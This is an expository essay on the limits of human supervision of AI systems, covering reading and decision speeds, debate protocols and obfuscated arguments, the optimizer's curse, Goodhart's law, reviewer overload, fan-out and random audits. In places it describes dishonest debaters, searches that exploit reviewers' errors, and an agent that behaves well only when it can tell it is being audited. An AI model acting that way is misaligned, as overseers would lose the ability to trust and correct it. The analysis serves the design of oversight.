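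A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose there are two possible answers and the person chooses the one that most of their samples favor. Suppose also that their confidence in an answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and matches how often that answer is right. They then choose correctly 66.7% of the time with one sample, 70% with three and 71.4% with five. Unlimited sampling would raise this only to 75%, because the person's information is imperfect.

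Suppose that each sample takes one second and acting on the decision takes ten. In an hour, a person who takes one sample per decision makes 327 decisions and gets 218 right. A person who takes three makes 277 and gets 194 right. Taking one sample yields more correct decisions per hour than taking three until acting takes 39 times as long as taking one sample.

The argument assumes that the person's beliefs are well calibrated, that the person can spend the time saved on more decisions of the same kind, and that no single error matters much. Even errors that are not catastrophic can change the result. In the example, if each wrong decision cancels out one right decision, taking three samples works slightly better than taking one.

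Deciding from a few samples fails when a rare outcome is catastrophic. Suppose a supervisor correctly believes that a command has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of wiping a database, and that the wipe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the command would do good. Approving such a command loses, on average, about nine times the value of a harmless one. But a supervisor who samples just one possible outcome before deciding will approve about 99 out of 100 of them. They would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of thinking of the wipe even once, and most of those samples would still favour approval. To reject the command, they have to weigh each outcome by how much good or harm it would do, as well as by its probability.

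Quick approvals may therefore be sensible for a supervisor whose machine makes only small, reversible mistakes. But they give almost no protection against the one proposal that matters most, and weeks of harmless proposals give the supervisor little reason to change the habit.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a more general estimate of human speed, putting the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. For a given task, Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions a person could take that would affect the result, then convert this number into bits.

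Typing is their main example. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five letters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard with about 30 keys might suggest 5 bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when the letters are random. Two words a second, times five letters, times one bit makes 10 bits per second. (Most people are slower. In the study of 168,000 volunteers behind the figure, the average was 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which works out at about 4 bits per second.)

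Measured rates could be low because fingers are slow. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister look at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Their other figures vary more than the headline figure suggests.

| Activity | Bits per second |
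|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

Some of the differences come from how researchers count bits. The figure for listening assumes 1 bit per letter, while the figure for speaking includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) counts every letter as 8 bits and gets 190 bits per second for a person reading four words a second. At five letters per word and 1 bit per letter, the same reader's rate would be 20 bits per second.

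The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight". He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 Comment. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they hold that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Their objection is a good reason not to call 10 bits per second the speed of the brain. It makes little difference to a supervisor reading a proposal, because both sides agree that this kind of deliberate work is slow.

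Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the decision counts, but coordinating muscles and touch to carry it out does not. All the measurements also come from what people do with their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question.

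Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how many proposals a person can judge, because it counts only the answers, and nearly all the work is in examining the proposals. The dispatcher with 1,800 routes an hour has to give one yes-or-no answer every two seconds. That is at most half a bit per second, a twentieth of the supposed limit, but the dispatcher still can't examine each route in that time.

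Zheng and Meister note that the eye handles a million signals at once, but people pursue only one line of deliberate thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A supervisor who has to examine twice as many proposals with the same care therefore needs about twice as long, whereas a machine's owner can often add processors to search more options in the same time.

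### Reading and judging a page

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a figure that Xie and Alanwar cite. A 500-word page takes about two minutes at that speed. People can skim at up to 700 words a minute, but they understand less when they do, as Zheng and Meister note.

A person can learn what a page claims in two minutes, but usually needs longer to find out whether it is right. Computer code offers some of the best evidence on careful reading, because researchers can count the defects that a reviewer finds. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed several hundred programs from a training course in which developers reviewed their own work. They concluded that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective pace, at which code reviews found a little over half of the defects. At 50 lines to a page, that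 means at least 15 minutes a page, and somebody else's code may well take longer.

Scientific peer review gives a rough idea of how fast people judge written arguments. Publons, a company that tracked peer reviews, put the median review time at five hours in its *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), or 15 minutes a page for a 20-page manuscript. That includes writing the report, but referees seldom redo the calculations or examine the raw data, and checking every step would take much longer.

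A working day might leave six hours for close reading, which is generous, since few people can concentrate that long.

| Kind of reading | Minutes per page | Pages in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading once, at normal speed | 2.1 | 171 |
| Careful review of code or argument | 15 | 24 |
| Checking every step of a dense proof (assumed pace) | 60 | 6 |

So one person can closely read about 24 pages a day. They could read 48 by spending half as long on each, but the radiologists' results suggest they would miss much more.

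A program that writes 50 words a second fills a page in ten seconds. It would produce the reviewer's 24 pages in four minutes.

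## Theory: checking one proposal from a much wider search

A person who reads far more slowly than a program writes may still be able to supervise it if checking its answer takes much less work than finding it did. Computer scientists have studied this difference for more than half a century, and it is often enormous. It helps a supervisor a lot with some claims about a proposal and hardly at all with others.

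### Checking and finding

Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip through 20 cities. From any starting point there are 19 choices for the next stop, then 18, and so on. Counting a trip and its reverse as one, there are 19!/2 different trips, or about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A computer that measured a billion of them every second would need almost two years to measure them all. But if the company only wants a trip under 1,000 km, a dispatcher can check the computer's proposal in a few minutes, however many trips the computer compared, by making sure it visits every city and adding up the 20 distances.

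A *certificate* is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim with much less work than it took to find the answer. Here the trip is the certificate, because it proves that a trip under 1,000 km exists. NP is the set of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates like this, and P is the set of those that a computer can answer quickly without one. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube.

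The claim that no shorter trip exists is much harder to check. Finding one shorter trip would refute it, but the proposed trip alone can't confirm it, because the claim is about all the other trips. No known type of short proof works for every set of cities.

In practice, a dispatcher can often confirm that a proposed trip is the shortest by computing a lower bound, a distance that every trip must at least equal. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, and together they are at least as long as the two shortest roads there. The dispatcher adds up the two shortest roads at every city and halves the total, because each road in a trip is counted at both ends. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle, 30 km by 40 km. The two shortest roads at each city add up to 70 km, so the bound is half of 280 km, or 140 km. Driving around the edge of the rectangle is exactly 140 km, so it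 is the shortest trip. For 20 cities, computing the bound requires looking at 190 distances instead of 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> trips.

This simple bound is sometimes much too low. If the cities form two clusters 300 km apart, the shortest roads at each city all stay inside its cluster, so the bound leaves out the 600 km of driving between the clusters. Better methods add the requirement that any round trip cross the gap at least twice. Even when a bound is below the length of the proposed trip, it limits how much shorter the best trip could be. If the proposed trip is 1,000 km and the bound is 980 km, the best trip is at most 2% shorter.

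A bound like this needs a complete description of the options and a formula for how good each one is. Route planning has both, but most decisions that people want to supervise have neither. Any fault in the formula also affects the bound. For example, the bound could prove that no highway is cheaper than the proposed one, but if the formula leaves out ugliness, it couldn't prove that the road is in the right place.

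Many proposals have no complete certificate, but a supervisor may still be able to test parts of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person questions a single AI model and accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of missing a false claim. If each check misses 20% of false claims, five independent checks would all miss the same one about once in 3,000 times, but five checks that always miss the same claims would still let 20% through.

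### Two advocates and a weak judge

A supervisor who can't compute a bound can ask someone else to look for a better option. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave more true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. If Alice answers "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether there is a better destination, but Bob can win by naming one. Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to compare two places and settle the last point in dispute, rather than go through every destination and all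 the arguments for each. If both systems play perfectly, Alice can win only by starting with the best destination.

So debate can, in principle, show that no better option exists, which the proposal alone can't. In the 20-city problem, the judge could compare Alice's trip with Bob's by adding up 40 distances. But if Bob doesn't offer a shorter trip, that is good evidence that none of the other 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> trips is shorter only if Bob would probably have found one that was.

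To find out which questions the game could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure. This judge can answer the questions in P without any statements, and those in NP with one statement from Alice. If Bob may reply, it can also determine whether there is a proposal to which nobody has a good objection. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

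Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also state how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that range in half and gives a figure for each half, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

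The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Bob has to know the correct count for every range. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle everything in PSPACE. They also worry that people may believe what they want to hear. If the judge firmly believes something that both systems know is false, an honest argument that depends on its being false may not persuade the judge.

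*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, on the same assumptions, requires the judge to read very little. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from the results before it. If the calculation is a circuit of a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn where Bob is pointing and three more to check that step.

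### Less work for the honest side

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a useful protocol needs a winning strategy that an honest system can carry out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that the honest side can win with only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

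One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the review and documents every step, with her reason for including or excluding each study. Suppose she excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree it has a clear flaw. Bob can challenge that one estimate. Human raters then look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

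A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. When people's judgements vary, the theorem requires that small shifts in those judgements have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If a shift of one percentage point in people's answers moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the constants in the paper imply that settling one challenge takes roughly 20 million human judgements. The proof requires only that this number stay fixed. A version designed for practical use could probably work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters would be enough.

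The larger restriction is that Alice must write out the whole argument, in steps that people could check if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is quite short. Both systems must also be able to predict very accurately how people would judge any step.

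### Flaws that neither side can locate

In a shorter form of debate, Alice states only the main claims and expands whichever one Bob challenges. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach, which they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem. In debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

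For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two big primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and much of the world's encryption has depended on how hard they are to find. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. He can only guess, and he becomes less likely to guess right each time Alice divides a range again.

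The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. A true conclusion may also rest on a thousand steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong without knowing which. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is honest, because nearly every step in the dishonest one is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Suppose one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, and that is enough to make the conclusion wrong. A judge who checks 22 steps at random will find the flaw about 2% of the time. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 steps are false, the same 22 checks will find a false step in a wrong argument about 90% of the time.

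*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by asking Bob only to estimate how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she gains points in proportion to Bob's error.

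Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

The theorem's two halves rest on different assumptions. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-question correctly can win if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A dishonest Alice loses on average even if neither condition holds, as long as Bob has enough computing power. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice when each claim has very few sub-claims. But the bound on how much Bob needs contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* sub-claims,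 which is about a billion when *q* is ten.

Stability rules out some perfectly good arguments. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, since a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. A long mathematical proof is not, because one false step can ruin it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims to a computer to check and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. (Their own theorem illustrates how delicate proofs are. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

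*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate at once, or pick a sub-claim to pursue. Suppose Alice lists two-thirds of the papers on a question as supporting an answer, and the judge will accept the answer if a majority do. If the answer is wrong, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim by picking a paper from it at random. If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the answer, a single error could change the result, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

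If each paper's support rests on a similar majority, and this continues for three levels, Bob still has at least a 1 in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false claim on each attempt. About 190 repetitions, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false answer 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements if there were 99 sub-claims at each level. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, not just on average. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for answers. The theorem still requires an argument that is stable at every level.

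### When the judge is wrong

These theorems treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a concept from the theory of computing. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes an oracle machine as an ordinary machine that can send questions it can't decide to something outside itself, and notes that Chiodo and colleagues use the idea to model human oversight. A person takes much longer than the single step an oracle needs, and may still get the answer wrong.

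Wrong verdicts do more damage when a system learns from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn how the judge decides, one verdict at a time. It constructs problems in which debaters with a perfect judge make only *d* mistakes before they have learned the right answers, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. This is a worst case, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in typical debates, but it shows that a small error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a small error rate in the system.

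Lechner and colleagues also question whether computing power is the right thing to study, because they think AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people don't know than by computing more. Barnes and Christiano make the related point that human experts often trust a conclusion because of long experience and couldn't write down an argument for it that a layperson could check. Unlike a calculation, an intuition based on a million examples may have no disputed step for a judge to examine.

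### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even a reviewer who is right on average makes some errors, and a wide search tends to find options that the reviewer overrates. Suppose each option has a true value *V*, but the reviewer sees only a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the reviewer's error. Let *V* and *E* be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The machine submits the option with the highest score, perhaps because its developers trained it to win the reviewer's approval.

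The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The highest of *n* scores is therefore √2 × *E*<sub>*n*</sub> on average, where *E*<sub>*n*</sub> is again the average largest of *n* standard normal draws. For five options *E*<sub>*n*</sub> is 1.16, so the winner appears to be worth 1.64. True value and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, and the winner is really worth 0.82.

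| Options searched | Winner appears to be worth | Winner is really worth | Best option is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The wider search is well worth having, since the winner from a million options is about four times as good as the winner from five. But the reviewer overrates the winner from a million by 3.44, compared with 0.82 for the winner from five, although they judge each option as well as before. The best of the million is worth 4.86 on average, but it usually loses to a worse option that the reviewer overrated more.

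Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. This still holds after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

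Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which means combining each score with what the reviewer knew about such options beforehand. In the example, the reviewer should simply halve every score. That corrects their expectations but leaves the same option in first place. The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The reviewer should multiply the first score by 1/(1 + 1) and the second by 1/(1 + 0.25), which gives 1.5 and 2.0, so the second option is the better choice. (The idea seems to have occurred to several people at about the same time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls a paper from 2007 that used a similar Bayesian analysis and that other researchers cited three times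 in 20 years.)

A fresh assessment removes the bias without any of these calculations. Suppose a second reviewer, whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's, scores only the winner. The second reviewer's error played no part in choosing the winner, so it still averages zero, and the new score averages 3.44, the winner's average true value. Any single new score can still be too high or too low by a point or so.

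The second reviewer's errors must be independent of the first's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, half of the exaggeration remains and the average second score is 5.16. Their errors could easily be correlated like this if both reviewers rely on the same checklist or the same AI model. The second review must also come after the search ends. If the machine keeps submitting options until the second reviewer approves one, it is selecting for that reviewer's errors too.

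Checks that only pass or fail a proposal have the same weakness. Suppose a check stops 999 out of 1,000 bad proposals chosen at random. Among a million bad options, about 1,000 will pass. A machine that searches for whatever passes may submit one of those every time, and the check will then stop none of its bad proposals. Checking a trip's length by adding up its distances avoids this problem because that check has no errors for the search to find.

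### Goodhart's law and rare, huge errors

In the example so far, a wider search always helped because very large errors were almost impossible. In other cases, very large errors do occur. If a map lists a ferry crossing as taking no time, a planner that compares five routes will rarely come across the error, but one that compares millions may send everyone onto the ferry.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one assessment in 1,000 also contains a blunder that adds at least 10 points to the score. Half of these blunders add more than 20 points, one in 10 adds more than 100, and one in 100 adds more than 1,000.

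| Options searched | True value of winner, ordinary errors only | True value of winner, with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The blunders hardly matter when the machine considers five options, but among 10,000 options there are about ten blunders, and the option with the biggest one nearly always wins. The winner's true value is then close to zero, the same as that of an option picked at random. The machine would have done better to stop after about a hundred options.

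A fresh assessment would expose such a winner at once, since its score would fall from hundreds or thousands of points to around zero. But the supervisor would learn only that the proposal should be rejected. To get a good one, somebody has to correct the scores and run the search again.

These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The saying goes back to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out when it is true. They studied how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

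When true value and error are both normally distributed, the average true value also keeps rising with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives half the threshold when the two have equal variances, as in the first example. They call this case "benign", although the score becomes less informative. In that example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.2 among options that score above 6.88, so the reviewer can hardly tell which of the top candidates is best.

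They also give an example in which searching harder makes the result worse. The errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to occur on the worst options, so average true value falls towards the lowest possible value as the threshold rises. Something similar could happen if a company picks the builder who promises the fastest finish, and the fastest builders are those who skip the safety inspections.

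*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates these outcomes to whether true value or error has the heavier tail. Searching for a high score remains useful if true value has the heavier tail, as may be true of inventions, a few of which are worth vastly more than the rest. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to that of true value, searching harder becomes useless and can then become harmful.

A supervisor will often not know which case they are in. A reviewer who audits 500 assessments has a 61% chance of seeing none of the one-in-1,000 blunders, and a reviewer who sees none would reasonably conclude that the scores are sound. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

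### What theory offers a supervisor

Theoretical results are most encouraging for judging a single proposal. A certificate can make the check quick and reliable, however many options the machine searched. Without a certificate, a capable opponent can direct the judge to the weakest point of a long argument, provided the argument is written out in full or is stable. But if the judgement is fallible, a wide search makes it less trustworthy, and the supervisor needs a check whose errors the machine wasn't selecting for.

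Theory is much less help in telling whether the search missed something better. A lower bound can settle this when the options and the goal can be specified precisely. Otherwise the supervisor has to rely on an opposing system that searches about as well as the machine and has an incentive to report any better option it finds. If the two systems were trained similarly, they may well miss the same options, and the supervisor will hear no objection.

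These results limit the work a person must do per question, but they don't show that a person can keep up with a stream of proposals. A supervisor who gets 1,800 questions an hour would have to do that work 1,800 times an hour. At a minute each, the 190 judgements needed for a single answer in the debate about papers would take more than three hours.

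## Theory: how much work one supervisor can cover

A reliable check helps only with the proposals somebody has time to check. *Coverage* is the share of all proposals a supervisor examines. If *A* proposals arrive each hour and a person can review *R* an hour, coverage can't stay above *R*/*A*. The dispatcher who can judge 60 of 1,800 routes an hour covers one in thirty.

### When proposals arrive too fast

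Much milder overload also leaves some work unreviewed. Suppose a company's AI agents propose 15 changes to its software every hour, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. The reviewer can check only 12 an hour, or at most 80% of them.

If changes wait for approval, the queue grows by three an hour. It reaches 24 changes after an eight-hour day and 120 after a five-day week, which is ten hours of review. The delay grows by two hours a day for as long as the agents keep up their pace.

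If the reviewer has to clear every change as it arrives, the time for each falls from five minutes to four. Suppose they stop 80% of the bad changes they examine for five minutes. If they keep spending five minutes on each, they can examine four-fifths of the changes and let the rest through, which stops 64% of the bad ones. Examining every change for four minutes is better only if it stops more than 64%. It probably will if most faults show at a glance. But if it takes three minutes just to understand what a change is for, the reviewer has only one minute left to find faults instead of two.

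According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when proposals arrive far faster than people can verify them, approval continues as a formality, and reviewers rely on indirect signals instead of understanding what they approve.

Queues form even when the reviewer is fast enough on average, because proposals come in bursts. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from proposal to verdict is 1/(*R* − *A*) hours, where *R* is the number of proposals the reviewer can handle per hour and *A* is the number that arrive. For a reviewer who can handle 12 an hour, that is 10 minutes when 6 arrive, an hour when 11 arrive and two hours when 11.5 arrive. Filling a reviewer's day almost completely therefore causes long delays.

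### Volume times load

Proposals also differ in how much work they take. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models supervisory load as volume times load per item. If *V* items arrive in some period, each needs *L* hours of review and reviewers have *C* hours between them, they can review everything properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

When the load exceeds the reviewer's capacity, the share of items they can cover at full depth is *C*/(*VL*). Naito divides the load per item into three parts: identifying the kind of statement (a fact, an inference or an opinion), judging it by the standard that fits, and doing what the verdict requires, such as writing a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI mainly reduces the judging, partly because reviewers check less when errors are rare.

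Overload can be hard to see from inside an organisation. Suppose 1,000 items arrive each month, 2% are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones. They catch 16 and miss 4. If the volume doubles and the same reviewers examine only half the items, they still catch 16 but now miss 24. A manager who tracks only the number of bad items caught won't notice the overload.

Naito's main result is that if load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load always overtakes capacity eventually. At 30% growth, doubling a fixed number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

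Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, partly with a score based on things anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. But Naito assumed the simulation's ranges instead of estimating them from data. If people learned to get round the score within about six years, the proposal did better than strengthening review alone in fewer than half of the runs.

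The model applies to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit. The model doesn't cover a company that supervises its own agents, because the company can choose to run fewer of them. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis.

The growth result depends on capacity growing more slowly than load. If AI tools let each reviewer handle 30% more every year, load growing at 30% would never catch up with capacity. Naito objects that people would have to verify the AI tools too. They would, but testing a tool on a sample of its verdicts could take far less work than checking them all.

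### Fan-out

Some machines run for a while and then need a person's help. *Fan-out* is the number of such machines that one person can supervise at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person must then spend on the robot.

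Suppose an AI agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 24 minutes and takes up a sixth of it for the supervisor, so one person can supervise six agents. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

The extra one is the agent that the person is helping while the other five run.

A longer neglect time isn't always better. A robot driving at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so the supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. Trust also affects neglect time, since people who doubt a robot's abilities step in sooner.

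Interaction effort is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out and calculating interaction effort from it. If a person can manage only four of the 20-minute agents, each must need about 20/3, or 6.7, minutes of attention, even if the person spends only one minute typing on each.

The effort each machine needs also tends to rise with the number of machines. The supervisor has to choose which machine to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into instructions. Olsen and Goodrich think working out the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Suppose each additional machine adds half a minute to the attention each one needs. Five machines would then need 6 minutes each, or 30 minutes of work in every 26-minute cycle, so the supervisor could manage only four.

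The formula assumes that machines never need help at the same moment and that the person always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and the time before the supervisor notices that something is wrong. If each agent in the first example waits three minutes to be noticed and one minute in the queue, fan-out falls from 6 to 20/8 + 1, or 3.5, so one person can supervise three agents.

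Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment where 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the person was busy with another one, but 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed the problem. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the person used.

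People struggled most with software that pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They got so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is weak evidence. The finding about unnoticed problems is somewhat stronger, since those problems accounted for most of the waiting at both low and high workloads.

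Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit, and a sensible target would be lower. Six agents that each need 4 minutes in every 24 keep a person busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

### Acting in time

A supervisor may get round to every machine and still be too late. To prevent a harm, they must satisfy a timing condition:

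time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adopts a definition of meaningful human control that similarly requires people to be able to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes".

A supervisor who meets the condition on average can still often act too late. Suppose they take an average of one minute to notice a problem and another 30 seconds to decide and act, and the harm becomes irreversible after two minutes. On average, they have half a minute to spare. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, in which most waits are short and a few are very long, they will be too late 22% of the time. To be late only 1% of the time, they would need about five minutes before the harm became irreversible.

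In the most automated version of the drone experiment, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A box on the screen announced each action, which should have helped the person notice it quickly. Thirty seconds would usually have been far too short to catch a problem that wasn't announced, given how long such problems went unnoticed.

The condition depends more on how long the machine's actions stay reversible than on how fast it acts. An agent might delete 10,000 files in a second, but if the company keeps backups for 30 days, the supervisor has 30 days to notice and restore them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend letting reviewers stop agents and roll back their actions. They also recommend slowing or pausing agents when reviewers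 have too much to do.

An agent's action is much harder to roll back when it affects another organisation. As Reid and colleagues point out, a company can't reverse a binding commitment or recall transferred data on its own. It has to get the other side's cooperation, pursue a contract dispute or go to court, all of which take much longer than the agent took to act.

### Random audits

A supervisor who can't examine everything can examine a random sample. If they examine a share *c* of all actions and spot a share *d* of the bad ones they examine, their chance of finding at least one of *b* bad actions is

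1 − (1 − *cd*)<sup>*b*</sup>

This table gives the chance for a supervisor who examines 5% of actions.

| Bad actions | Finds at least one, if they spot every bad action examined | Finds at least one, if they spot half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

The total number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how much work a 5% sample takes. The formula holds only if an agent can't keep its bad actions out of the sample. An agent that could tell when somebody was going to examine its work might behave well only then.

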